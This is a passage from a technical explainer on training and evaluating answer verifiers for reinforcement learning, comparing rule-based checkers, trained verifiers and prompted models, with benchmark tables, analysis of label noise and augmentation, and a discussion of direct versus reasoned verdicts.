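| xVerify-0.5B | 96.9 / 95.5 | 93.7 / 80.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 97.3 / 96.2 | 95.7 / 86.2 |
| xVerify-14B | 97.2 / 96.7 | 95.7 / 90.2 |

The rule-based programs do badly overall partly because they cover only some kinds of question. Math-Verify isn't designed for answers in words, and the OpenCompass figures include only mathematics and multiple choice. JudgeLM and CompassJudger belong to a generation of judges trained mainly to score or compare the quality of responses, rather than to check whether answers are correct. GPT-4o is the strongest rival, but its score may be slightly too high because it produced the first two rounds of labels, which people then checked.

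The smallest xVerify model is almost as accurate overall as the largest, and within a point of GPT-4o. The xVerify models differ more on mathematics from unfamiliar datasets, where F1 falls by almost 14 points for the 0.5B model, 9 for the 3B and less than 6 for the 14B.

The 0.5B model is still 91.9% accurate on those mathematics questions, but the accuracy and F1 figures in Chen and colleagues' table imply that it rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the right answers. The same figures imply that only about a fifth of the answers in this group are right, so a verifier can reach almost 80% accuracy by rejecting everything. A developer who wants a very small verifier for mathematics should measure its recall on new datasets instead of relying on its overall accuracy.

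Math-Verify does far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' tests. By the same calculation, it accepted only about half of the right answers in the generalisation set. Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the answer format by leaving it unspecified in some prompts and adding examples with rewritten answers, which probably explains much of the difference. Asking every model to put its answer in a box is an easy way to make rules work better.

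### What training a verifier still buys

GPT-4o and the older judges are now weak baselines. A newer comparison by Zhao and colleagues (2026) includes two general models not trained as verifiers, the small commercial model GPT-5.4-Mini and the open model Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks, including SCI-VerifyBench, which covers science questions.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
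|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained* | | | | |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.3 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | – |
| *Prompted only* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 96.3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 87.8 |

GPT-5.4-Mini averages 91.03% with the benchmarks' own prompts, and the trained verifier CompassVerifier-32B averages 89.37%. The two are level on VerifierBench, which CompassVerifier's developers built. Qwen3-4B averages 89.31%, nearly matching CompassVerifier-32B at an eighth of the size, and it beats xVerify-8B by at least three points on every benchmark. However, Qwen3-4B had the advantage of a prompt that Zhao and colleagues had refined on other verification examples. They also took the trained verifiers' scores from other teams' reports, so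 gaps of a point or less mean little.

Trained verifiers still have the top score in every column. On the three benchmarks reported for it, CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B averages 92.7%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 89.8% for Qwen3-4B. But it can run calculations with a tool, so some of its lead may come from the tool rather than the training.

A prompted open model such as Qwen3-4B also has the open weights and fixed behaviour that developers often give as reasons to train a verifier. A company can update or withdraw a commercial model, which may make last year's benchmark scores impossible to reproduce. With an open model, the developer can keep a copy of the weights and the prompt, and can change a convention by editing a sentence in the prompt.

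Training helps most at very small sizes. Huang and colleagues compared several models on responses that Math-Verify had rejected, where a verifier has to recognise right answers in unusual forms. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which wasn't trained as a verifier, found 54% of the right answers, and 67% of the answers it accepted were right. For general-verifier, a trained verifier of the same size, the figures were 86% and 90%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained models were given the question and the untrained ones were given only the two answers. Matching π/4 with 45°, for example, is harder when the input doesn't show that the question is about an angle.

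A small verifier is useful because reinforcement learning requires so many verdicts. Judging Chen and colleagues' test set with GPT-4o cost $13.09, or $20.15 when the model reasoned first, which is affordable for scoring a benchmark. But Huang and colleagues generate 8,192 responses at each training step, so 500 steps would cost almost $8,800 at GPT-4o's price without reasoning. They instead ran a 1.5B model on their own hardware after a rule-based check, which added 25.7% to the training time.

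A developer should test a prompted open model on a few hundred labelled responses before collecting any training data. If the model is accurate enough but too slow, training a smaller one to replace it is a reasonable next step. If its mistakes come from a convention missing from the prompt, adding it is much quicker than training a new model.

### Letting a model recheck the rejections

Rules and models make different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. In Huang and colleagues' cascade, Math-Verify checks each response first. Its acceptances are final, and a language model decides on any answer that Math-Verify rejects.

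The table gives precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four mathematics datasets. Math-Verify alone has a precision of 99.5 and a recall of 92.9.

| Model | Alone: precision / recall | After Math-Verify: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted | 97.5 / 76.1 | 98.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 99.2 / 92.6 | 99.0 / 95.8 |
| xVerify-3B, trained | 99.3 / 95.2 | 99.4 / 98.1 |
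| general-verifier 1.5B, trained | 99.1 / 97.2 | 99.1 / 98.8 |

Every cascade accepts more of the correct answers than its rules or its model alone. The smallest reasoning model gains most, because on its own it rejects almost a quarter of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute these rejections to small models overthinking easy cases, which the rules in a cascade settle before they reach the model.

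Whether a cascade improves on rules alone depends on two quantities. Suppose the rules reject a share *n* of right answers, and the model then recovers a share *c* of those. Recall rises by *nc*. If the model also accepts a share *w* of the wrong answers it sees, the false-positive rate rises by almost exactly *w*, since rules that rarely accept a wrong answer pass nearly all of them on. The cascade therefore raises *J* only if

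$$nc > w$$

In mathematics, Math-Verify rejects about 7% of right answers. A model that recovers 78% of them, as xVerify-3B did on average, adds about 5.5 points of recall, so it is worthwhile only if it accepts fewer than 5.5% of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that xVerify-3B accepted only 1% to 2%. The language model in Gupta and Joshi's comparison accepted a third of wrong answers and would do far more harm than good here. In general science, where Math-Verify rejects 53% of right answers, the same rate of recovery would add 41 points, so even a model that accepts a fairly large share of wrong answers could help.

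This design can correct only the rules' false negatives. If Math-Verify accepts 16 miles for 16 km, the model never sees the response. If the program that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 replaced Math-Verify, the cascade would make that mistake too, however good the model was. The cascade also rejects a correct response when both the rules and the model reject it, and it cannot correct a wrong reference answer.

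A cascade saves more model calls when more of the responses are right. In the invented example with 60 right answers out of 100, the rules accept 53 responses and the model has to check the other 47. If only 10 of the 100 are right, the model has to check 87. A cascade therefore saves the fewest calls early in training or on very hard benchmarks, where most responses are wrong.

### Letting rules reject as well

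Zhao and colleagues' code modules can reject a response as well as accept it, so their cascade can also correct the model's false positives. The modules decided 2,665 of 8,295 benchmark cases, which saved 32% of the model calls, and in 149 of those cases the model alone would have been wrong. With the same prompt, average accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 89.3% to 91.6% for Qwen3-4B.

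Obvious rules don't achieve this. Zhao and colleagues also tried putting a few generic checks in front of GPT-5.4-Mini, such as an exact match of the final answer or the same multiple-choice letter. These checks decided 502 cases but overturned 15 of the model's correct verdicts, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

One rule in the successful version shows why rules need narrow conditions. A reference gives a maize plant's genotype as AaCCRr, and the response gives AaCCrr. Many normalisers convert text to lower case before comparing it, which makes the two identical. In genetics, the capital letter marks a different version of the gene, so the response is wrong. Zhao and colleagues' rule keeps the capitals, rejects a response only if it can extract a complete identifier from both answers, and gives no verdict if the reference appears anywhere in the response.

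They tested every new module on 5,000 labelled examples and discarded any that introduced an error. In a separate check on up to 200 candidate modules, the full set of tests admitted 20. Without the run over all the examples, the tests admitted 51, and these made 17 errors that the run would have caught. The final modules never disagreed with a benchmark label in their 2,665 decisions. Developers can test their own rules the same way, by running each new one over a fixed set of labelled responses and letting it overrule the model only if it makes no mistakes there.

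## Collecting and labelling the training examples

A training example for a verifier consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. Existing datasets supply the questions and reference answers, and models can generate millions of responses. Labels are harder to get because someone has to check each response against the reference answer accurately before the verifier has been trained.

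Fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the label. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), an early version of this method without reference answers, the model reads a question and a solution and learns to produce Yes or No as its next token. An answer verifier also reads the reference. For each example with label *v*, training reduces the loss

$$-\log p(v \mid q, a_{\text{ref}}, r)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label. The formula is the same whether the label is true or false, so a verifier can learn wrong verdicts as easily as right ones.

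Besides xVerify, CompassVerifier and CoSineVerifier, two verifiers have published training recipes. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes general-verifier, the 1.5B model from Huang and colleagues' comparison. It starts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses it as the main baseline. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7B verifier trained at Tencent.

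| Verifier | Responses | Source of the main training labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 191,600 | GPT-4o twice, then people for harder mathematics and disagreements | 43,204 |
| CompassVerifier | 1,325,293 | DeepSeek-V3 with several prompts | 96,832 |
| CoSineVerifier (direct verdict) | 1,140,046 | three models, three times each, then o3 for the closest votes | 73,714 |
| general-verifier | eight per question | Gemini 2.0 Flash | – |
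| Tencent's verifier | 160,000 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 160,000 |

### Collecting varied responses

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues ran 19 models on 24 datasets with eight kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included five solved examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning and fixed the format of the answer. A verifier trained only on responses ending with "The answer is" could learn to look for those words and fail when they were missing.

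The resulting dataset, VAR, has a training set of 36,941 responses from 15 of the models and 17 of the datasets, and augmentation raises the total to 43,204. Some questions recur many times. The training set has only 20 questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, but these account for 1,333 examples, or about 67 each. More responses to the same question show the verifier new ways to reach and write an answer, but they add little variety in the questions.

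Liu and colleagues collected responses, including broken ones, from 53 models for CompassVerifier. Feng and colleagues used 14 models for CoSineVerifier and took many of their questions from competition-level mathematics and science, where verifiers often fail.

If the verifier will provide rewards for reinforcement learning, a reinforcement learning run is a good source of responses to train it on. Su and colleagues trained a 7B policy on 40,000 exam questions, half school mathematics and half college-level questions in many subjects. The policy wrote four responses to each question, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them, and the team kept all 160,000 verdicts as training data. Because the policy changes as it learns, the responses include the uneven quality and formatting errors that the verifier will have to handle when it provides rewards. Su and colleagues report that earlier verifiers needed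 far more data, such as 800,000 examples for mathematics alone.

Ma and colleagues put more work into selecting the questions. They started with about 5 million items from the web, returned to the original pages, and kept questions with answers written by people. Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked about 1 million with short, checkable answers. After removing mathematics questions below university level, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight solutions to each remaining question. They dropped questions that Gemini always got wrong, which are often faulty, and those it always got right. About 230,000 questions remained, each with both right and wrong solutions. This mix helps train a verifier because the question alone doesn't reveal the label.

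Ma and colleagues released these questions as WebInstruct-verified, and Su and colleagues released 570,000 examples from many subjects. A developer can start from either collection, but should still label responses by the conventions the verifier must follow.

### Dropping the cases on which models agree

Most responses are easy to judge, and training on them changes a verifier very little. If the verifier already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, compared with 1.2 at a probability of 0.3. Liu and colleagues therefore used models to filter out the easy cases in three stages.

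1. **Small models vote.** Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters judge each response without writing any reasoning. On three mathematics datasets, Math-Verify votes too. If all the verdicts agree, the team drops the response.
2. **A larger model votes with itself.** DeepSeek-V3 judges the remaining responses with several prompts that ask for reasoning. If its verdicts agree, the response joins the training set with that label. Some datasets needed special prompts, such as Chinese instructions for Chinese questions.
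3. **People decide the rest.** Annotators labelled about 5,000 of the remaining disputed responses, mostly for the VerifierBench test set.

The second stage produced 54,420 training examples, about 4% of the original collection. These cases were difficult for the small models, but DeepSeek-V3 judged them consistently.

Most of the disputed responses that people reviewed were wrong, so Liu and colleagues suggest that language models tend to accept too many wrong answers. But their filter could hide the opposite mistake, because if every model rejects a right answer, there is no dispute and no person reviews it.

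Feng and colleagues collected nine verdicts on each response, three each from CompassVerifier-32B, Qwen3-32B and a 4B Qwen3 model. They kept only the responses whose verdicts were not unanimous. Their text gives the number kept as 63,714 and their tables give 63,374, about 5.6% of the responses in either case.

This filter changed the mix of questions considerably. The table shows several source groups' shares of the dataset before and after filtering, calculated from Feng and colleagues' counts.

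| Source | Before | After | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 39.7% | 31.6% | 4.4% |
| Mathematics | 23.8% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 9.7% | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| KorBench and BBH (puzzles and logical reasoning) | 1.9% | 18.3% | 54.4% |
| C-Eval and CMMLU (Chinese multiple-choice exams) | 9.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Puzzles grew from 2% of the data to 18%, while mathematics shrank from 24% to 14%, which is odd for a verifier meant for calculations. Perhaps most of the mathematics answers were easy to check, while the puzzles often had long answers that models struggled to compare. But the models may also have agreed on wrong verdicts because they made the same mistakes in mathematics, and the filter doesn't distinguish these cases from the easy ones.

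Feng and colleagues traced 6% of the disputed cases, about 3,800, to a defective question or reference answer. A developer should remove these cases before training, since no label for them is reliable.

Dropping easy cases doesn't seem to make a verifier worse at judging them. CoSineVerifier-4B, which was trained mainly on disputed responses, scores 95.7% on VerifyBench, where most verifiers do well. Checking a few hundred of the dropped responses by hand or with a program is still worthwhile, because that is the only way to find mistakes that all the models share.

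### Labels from people and from stronger models

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label every response twice, each time with a different prompt that asked for reasoning. People then labelled the harder mathematics problems and any response whose two labels differed. For the test and generalisation sets, people checked all 10,560 responses that existed before augmentation.

The work took eight annotators 15 working days. Six did most of the labelling, and two with master's degrees handled difficult cases and disagreements. Annotators used a LaTeX compiler for formulas they couldn't read and could leave unfamiliar material to a more qualified colleague. Under their guidelines, a response that has nothing to do with the question is wrong even if it happens to contain the right answer.

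General-verifier and Tencent's verifier learned from a single model's labels, which is much cheaper. To see how well general-verifier had learned from Gemini, Ma and colleagues tested it on 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. It accepted 78.7% of them, compared with 22.2% for a rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify. However, the test included no answers that Gemini had rejected, so it doesn't measure false positives, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

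Su and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts with GPT-4o's, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two models agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for other subjects. If each model accepts half of the responses, a kappa of 0.86 means that they agree 93% of the time. The open model can therefore replace GPT-4o with little change in the labels, but both models could still make the same mistakes. A majority vote over several Qwen verdicts barely changed the agreement, so the team used one verdict per response.

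### How a teacher's mistakes become the student's

A student model can correct some of its teacher's mistakes and make others worse. Suppose the teacher mislabels a share *e* of some type of response, such as right answers in unsimplified form. If the student can recognise the type but can't tell which labels are wrong, its loss is lowest when it gives the wrong label a probability of *e*. It then returns the more likely label, so on these responses it is always right if *e* is 10% and always wrong if *e* is 60%.

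Scattered labelling mistakes therefore tend to average out, while the student model learns the consistent ones. This helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher. CompassVerifier-7B averages 87.5% on VerifierBench, while DeepSeek-V3, which labelled its base training set, averages 79.1%. The comparison somewhat overstates the student's advantage, because DeepSeek-V3 gave direct verdicts in the test but wrote out its reasoning when it labelled the training data.

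Different models are likely to make the same calculation mistakes. Suppose the reference is 2 + √3 and the response gives √(7 + 4√3). These are equal, because (2 + √3)² = 7 + 4√3, but a model that doesn't do the algebra will probably reject the response. If every model in the vote rejects it, the filters of Liu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both discard it as easy. Using the models' agreed verdict as the label would be worse, because the verifier would learn to reject a correct answer.

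Agreement is strong evidence only if the models make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1 - p)$$

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and about 6% of the agreed labels are still wrong, compared with 10% for one model alone.

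Feng and colleagues' nine votes come from only three models, all from the Qwen family, since CompassVerifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5. The team sent a response to o3 only if more than three of the nine verdicts differed from the rest, which means a 5–4 split when there are two possible verdicts. If CompassVerifier rejected a response three times and the two Qwen3 models accepted it three times each, the vote would be 6–3 and the team would not send the response to o3.

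For numbers and formulas, a calculation is better evidence than another model's vote. A program can evaluate both answers or test whether their difference simplifies to zero, as Math-Verify does. Its mistakes usually come from parsing the answers incorrectly, so they differ from a language model's mistakes. If the program and the models disagree, a person should decide the label.

### Rewriting examples without spoiling the labels

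Augmentation turns one labelled example into several. Chen and colleagues replaced the letters of multiple-choice options with Roman or Arabic numerals, and added or removed wrong options. They also varied how the answer was stated, using 20 phrasings, 18 kinds of symbol around the answer and 5 kinds of spacing or punctuation. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of each reference answer, and the team rewrote the final answers of responses in the same way.

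An incorrectly rewritten formula creates a wrong label, so Liu and colleagues check every one. They first put the reference answer into a standard form, then DeepSeek-V3 writes one to three alternatives. A computer-algebra program tests whether each alternative equals the original, and experts also review some of the alternatives. This produced 18,118 examples from 14 scientific and engineering fields.

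They also created examples from known mistakes. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled responses and wrote down why models had misjudged them, for example because a model accepted an answer with the right option letter but the wrong text. The team sorted these explanations into more than 40 types and wrote 34 templates, each describing a kind of question and a kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 used the templates to write 24,294 new examples.

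The team prepared CompassVerifier for long responses by cutting the first 20%, 40% or 60% of a model's reasoning, or changing the markers around it, while keeping the original label. They also paraphrased the verifier's instructions so that it wouldn't depend on one prompt. The paraphrasing seems to have worked, since CompassVerifier-7B's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard fell only from 88.1% to 86.0% when the benchmark's prompt replaced its own. With the benchmark's prompt, xVerify and Tencent's verifier stopped following the instructions altogether.

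An example from Ma and colleagues shows how one response can produce many training examples. The task is to find the work needed to push a 1 kg box 1 metre across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The reference answer is 4.9 J and the model's answer is 4.9 N·m. Suppose the full response is "Friction is 0.5 × 1 × 9.8 = 4.9 N, so the work is 4.9 N × 1 m = 4.9 N·m." For the labels below, a correct answer must be within 1% of the reference and have the right unit.

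| Change | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 N·m | correct |
| Write the number as a fraction | 49/10 N·m | correct |
| Convert the unit | 0.0049 kJ | correct |
| Remove the first sentence half, keep the end | 4.9 N·m | correct |
| Round *g* to 10 m/s² | 5 J | incorrect, 2% too high |
| Change the unit to one of force | 4.9 N | incorrect |
| Add a prefix without changing the number | 4.9 kJ | incorrect |
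| Cut the response after "so the work is" | none | no answer |
| Ask for a torque, with reference 4.9 N·m | 4.9 J | incorrect |

The last row uses the same two quantities as the first but has the opposite label, because a torque is not an energy. A verifier has to read the question to get both right. The shortened response is also useful because it still contains "4.9" and a careless verifier might accept it.

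Some of the changes should make a right answer wrong. If all the rewritten answers were correct, the verifier could learn to accept anything in an unusual form. The developer should also split the questions into training and test sets before rewriting anything. Otherwise variants of the box question could appear in both, and the test score would be too high.

### Writing rare cases from scratch

Some errors appear too rarely in collected responses for a verifier to learn to recognise them. Among Feng and colleagues' disputed cases, about 54 responses (0.085%) are cut off and about 8 (0.013%) contain meaningless repetition. To fill such gaps, they gave o3 an example of a mistake and asked it to write a new question, reference, response and label that tested the same weakness. They added 10,000 synthetic examples to the direct verifier's training set. They describe all of these as rare cases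 in the main text, but list 2,000 rare cases and 8,000 difficult ones in the appendix.

Their method for finding difficult cases can also collect wrong labels. o3 writes new examples, the current verifier judges them, and the team keeps those on which the verifier's verdict differs from o3's label. Suppose that o3 mislabels 5% of its examples and the verifier misjudges 10%, independently of each other. They will disagree on

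$$0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 14\%$$

of the examples. In 4.5 of those 14 percentage points the verifier is right and the label is wrong, so almost a third of the "difficult" examples have the wrong label. A developer who selects examples this way should check the ones that remain, even if a sample of the original set looked clean.

### What augmentation adds

Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier-7B with and without their two main kinds of augmentation and tested it on VerifierBench. The table also gives the size of each training set, calculated from the sizes of its parts.

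| Training set | Examples | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected responses only | 54,420 | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With equivalent formulas | 72,538 | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| With examples based on known mistakes | 78,714 | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With both | 96,832 | 87.5% | 83.4% |

Together, the two kinds of augmentation raise accuracy by 3.5 points. This is less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably fix some of the same errors. With 2,817 test items, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is about 0.7 points, so the overall improvement is convincing, but the gap between the two kinds is too small to show which is better.

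Part of the gain may come from having more data, since the largest training set is 78% bigger than the smallest. Training on an equally large set of ordinary responses would have separated the effect of size from the effect of the augmented examples. The improvement may also be smaller on other benchmarks, because the annotators who labelled VerifierBench helped identify the error types on which the templates are based. The augmented examples therefore teach some of the conventions that the benchmark tests.

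Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their direct verifier, CoSineVerifier-4B. Removing the examples with majority-vote labels lowered accuracy most on two of the benchmarks, and removing the synthetic rare cases also reduced accuracy. Collected responses with carefully chosen labels seem to matter more than synthetic ones, so it makes sense to spend the labelling budget on them first.

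### Fine-tuning settings

The training itself is fairly routine. All three teams go through the data once.

| | xVerify | CompassVerifier | CoSineVerifier (direct verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 14 models from five families | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Maximum input, in tokens | – | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Hardware | several GPU servers | 8 A100 GPUs | 32 A800 GPUs |

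xVerify's learning rate is higher because Chen and colleagues used QLoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. This needs much less memory than updating the whole model, as Liu and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on their test set stopped rising above 7 billion parameters, and they suspected overfitting. But their models from 7B to 32B all score between 97.2% and 97.5%, and differences that small could easily be chance.

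Training on CompassVerifier's 96,832 examples in batches of 32 takes about 3,000 updates. So if a review of the verifier's mistakes finds a group of wrong labels, correcting them and retraining takes little work compared with collecting the data.

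## Choosing what the verifier reads and how much it writes

The compute needed to run a verifier depends on its size, how much text it reads and how much it writes. It may read a single number or a response of several thousand tokens (the pieces of words that models process). It may write only a one-token verdict, such as "Correct", or a thousand tokens of reasoning before the verdict. Reading the whole response usually improves accuracy a little. Reasoning helps general models and verifiers trained to reason, but it can make a verifier worse if it was trained to answer immediately.

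### How much of the response to read

Suppose a tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. The question asks how many minutes the tank takes to empty and what the rate is in litres per hour, so the answers are 30 and 480. The response first finds the 30 minutes, then tries 8 × 24 = 192, corrects itself, and ends with "the rate is 480 litres per hour" and 480 in a box.

| The verifier reads | What it sees | Problem |
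|---|---|---|
| The boxed answer | 480 | no first answer, no unit |
| The last lines | 480 litres per hour | no first answer |
| The full response | 30 minutes, 192, 480 litres per hour | it has to ignore 192 and read far more text |

A verifier that reads only the boxed answer also can't correct an extraction mistake. For questions with one answer, showing it the last lines of the response is a reasonable compromise. Many reasoning models end with a short summary, and showing the verifier that summary is better than showing it a fixed number of lines.

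Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what a verifier gains from reading the full response rather than only the final answer. Their benchmark is also called *VerifyBench*, but it covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered each question and put its final answer in a box. People labelled the responses, which average 4,553 tokens. Each verifier read the question, the reference answer and either the boxed answer or the full response, with an output limit of either 8 or about 4,000 tokens.

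With the 8-token limit, xVerify-9B judged 89.1% of the responses correctly from the boxed answer and 91.0% from the full response. Using the full response raised accuracy by 2 points in physics and lowered it slightly in chemistry. It took roughly 240,000 extra input tokens for each additional correct verdict, which isn't worthwhile for scoring a benchmark of short boxed answers. The gain would probably be larger for questions with several parts, or for models that often leave out the box.

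The output limit has to suit the model. When given full responses and limited to 8 output tokens, the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's distilled models returned no valid verdicts, because they reason first and reached the limit before giving a verdict.

### Strict and lenient verifiers

Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate than general models, but they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The table shows the mathematics results for full responses and the longer output limit. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which imply that about 362 of roughly 1,000 mathematics responses are right.

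| Verifier | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained | 81.6% | 55.8% | 4% | 0.52 |
| general-verifier, trained | 68.8% | 88.1% | 42% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 70.8% | 74.3% | 31% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 85.4% | 80.1% | 12% | 0.68 |

xVerify-8B is very strict. It accepts few wrong answers but rejects almost half of the right ones. However, general-verifier is also a trained verifier, and it is the most lenient of the four. Strictness therefore seems to come from xVerify's particular training and not from training in general. Qwen3-14B has the best balance even though every model used xVerify's prompt, which should have favoured xVerify.

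Some of the recall figures are unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B gives direct verdicts, so the output limit should make little difference. Its mathematics accuracy is about 78% under both limits, but its published recall is 92% under one and 48% under the other. The recall figures for two xVerify models also seem to have been swapped between the two tables. The figures for xVerify-8B agree, but the other three models in the table above have only one set of results for full responses, so their figures can't be cross-checked.

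The high share of right answers also makes the physics scores look better than they are. About 88% of the physics responses are right, so a program that accepted every response would score higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 86.7%.

### Unfamiliar prompts

A verifier's instructions are part of its input too, and changing them can matter more than giving it the full response. Two teams tested this on VerifyBench-Hard. Liu and colleagues replaced each model's usual prompt with the benchmark's own. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of xVerify's prompt that allows reasoning. The paper's own model, also called SCI-Verifier, is trained to reason before each verdict.

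| Model | Tested by | Usual prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | Liu and colleagues | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Liu and colleagues | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Liu and colleagues | 78.5% | 63.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Zheng and colleagues | 88.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Zheng and colleagues | 88.7% | 75.4% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 90.3% | 89.7% |

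CompassVerifier-32B fell by 2.9 points in the first test, but its F1 fell further, from 81.1% to 74.3%. Since 291 of the 1,000 responses are right, these figures imply that it accepted about 76% of the right answers with its own prompt and 66% with the other, while accepting about 5% of the wrong answers with either. The unfamiliar prompt therefore made the verifier stricter, which would bias a benchmark score downwards. xVerify and Tencent's verifier couldn't follow the unfamiliar prompt at all.

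No prompt is best for every model and benchmark. The alternative prompt raised the open model GPT-oss-20B's score from 70.3% to 78.1% on SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues' science benchmark, but lowered it from 85.9% to 79.5% on VerifyBench-Hard. A developer should use a trained verifier with the prompt it was trained with, and try several prompts before rejecting a general model.

### Direct and reasoned verdicts

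A verifier can give a direct verdict as the first token it writes, or a reasoned verdict after working such as "8 litres a minute is 480 litres an hour, which matches the reference". Written steps are especially useful for arithmetic, because the model can read each result back before using it.

A direct verdict comes with a measure of confidence. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer can compare the two that matter:

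$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

Suppose Yes has a probability of 0.54, No has 0.36 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Then *c* is 0.6. If the software always takes the likelier verdict, it returns Yes every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it returns Yes 60% of the time, and two runs on the same response disagree 48% of the time. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance, describes this kind of instability in its direct verifier, which sometimes accepted 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹ and sometimes rejected it.

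The developer can also change the threshold. Accepting an answer only when *c* is at least 0.9 reduces false positives but rejects more correct answers. The developer should use labelled responses to set the threshold, because a *c* of 0.9 doesn't mean that the verdict is right 90% of the time.

This measure is less useful when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "the two values match", the probability of Yes is usually close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. Sampling several reasoned verdicts and counting how many accept the answer gives a better measure, but five samples require five times as much output.

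### Where reasoning lowers accuracy

Feng and colleagues compared direct and reasoned verdicts when they tested CoSineVerifier. The table gives accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard and the average number of tokens each model wrote per verdict.

| Model | Verdict | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B | direct | 85.2% | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | reasoned | 82.6% | 235 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | direct | 88.9% | 1 |
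| CompassVerifier-32B | reasoned | 86.5% | 213 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B | direct | 85.4% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | reasoned | 80.3% | 1,157 |
| CoSineVerifier-32B | direct | 90.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoned | 85.2% | 799 |
| o3 | reasoned | 88.7% | 207 |

Both CompassVerifier models lose about 2.5 points on one benchmark when they reason, but the harm is mostly limited to that benchmark. On the ordinary VerifyBench, the 7B model's accuracy doesn't change and the 32B model loses 0.4 points. On SCI-VerifyBench, the 32B model gains 0.2 points.

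The two direct CoSineVerifier models are fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 models below them. Training raised accuracy by about 5 points at each size and removed almost all of the output. But the trained and untrained models also differ in the kind of verdict they give, so this comparison can't show that reasoning itself is harmful. Qwen3-4B's score also varies between tests. Zheng and colleagues measured 83.4% for it on the same benchmark, which would cut the trained 4B model's lead to 2 points.

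GPT-4o gives a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning because the same model is used with and without it. On Chen and colleagues' test set, reasoning raised the total cost from $13.09 to $20.15 and produced about 34 more correct verdicts, or 21 cents for each additional one. On their generalisation set, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy.

### Where reasoning raises accuracy

ByteDance reports a large gain in accuracy from reasoning. Its Seed-Verifier follows human-written principles and directly answers YES or NO, while its Seed-Thinking-Verifier was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about each comparison. On 456 hand-labelled responses, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%, or about 79 mistakes against 3.

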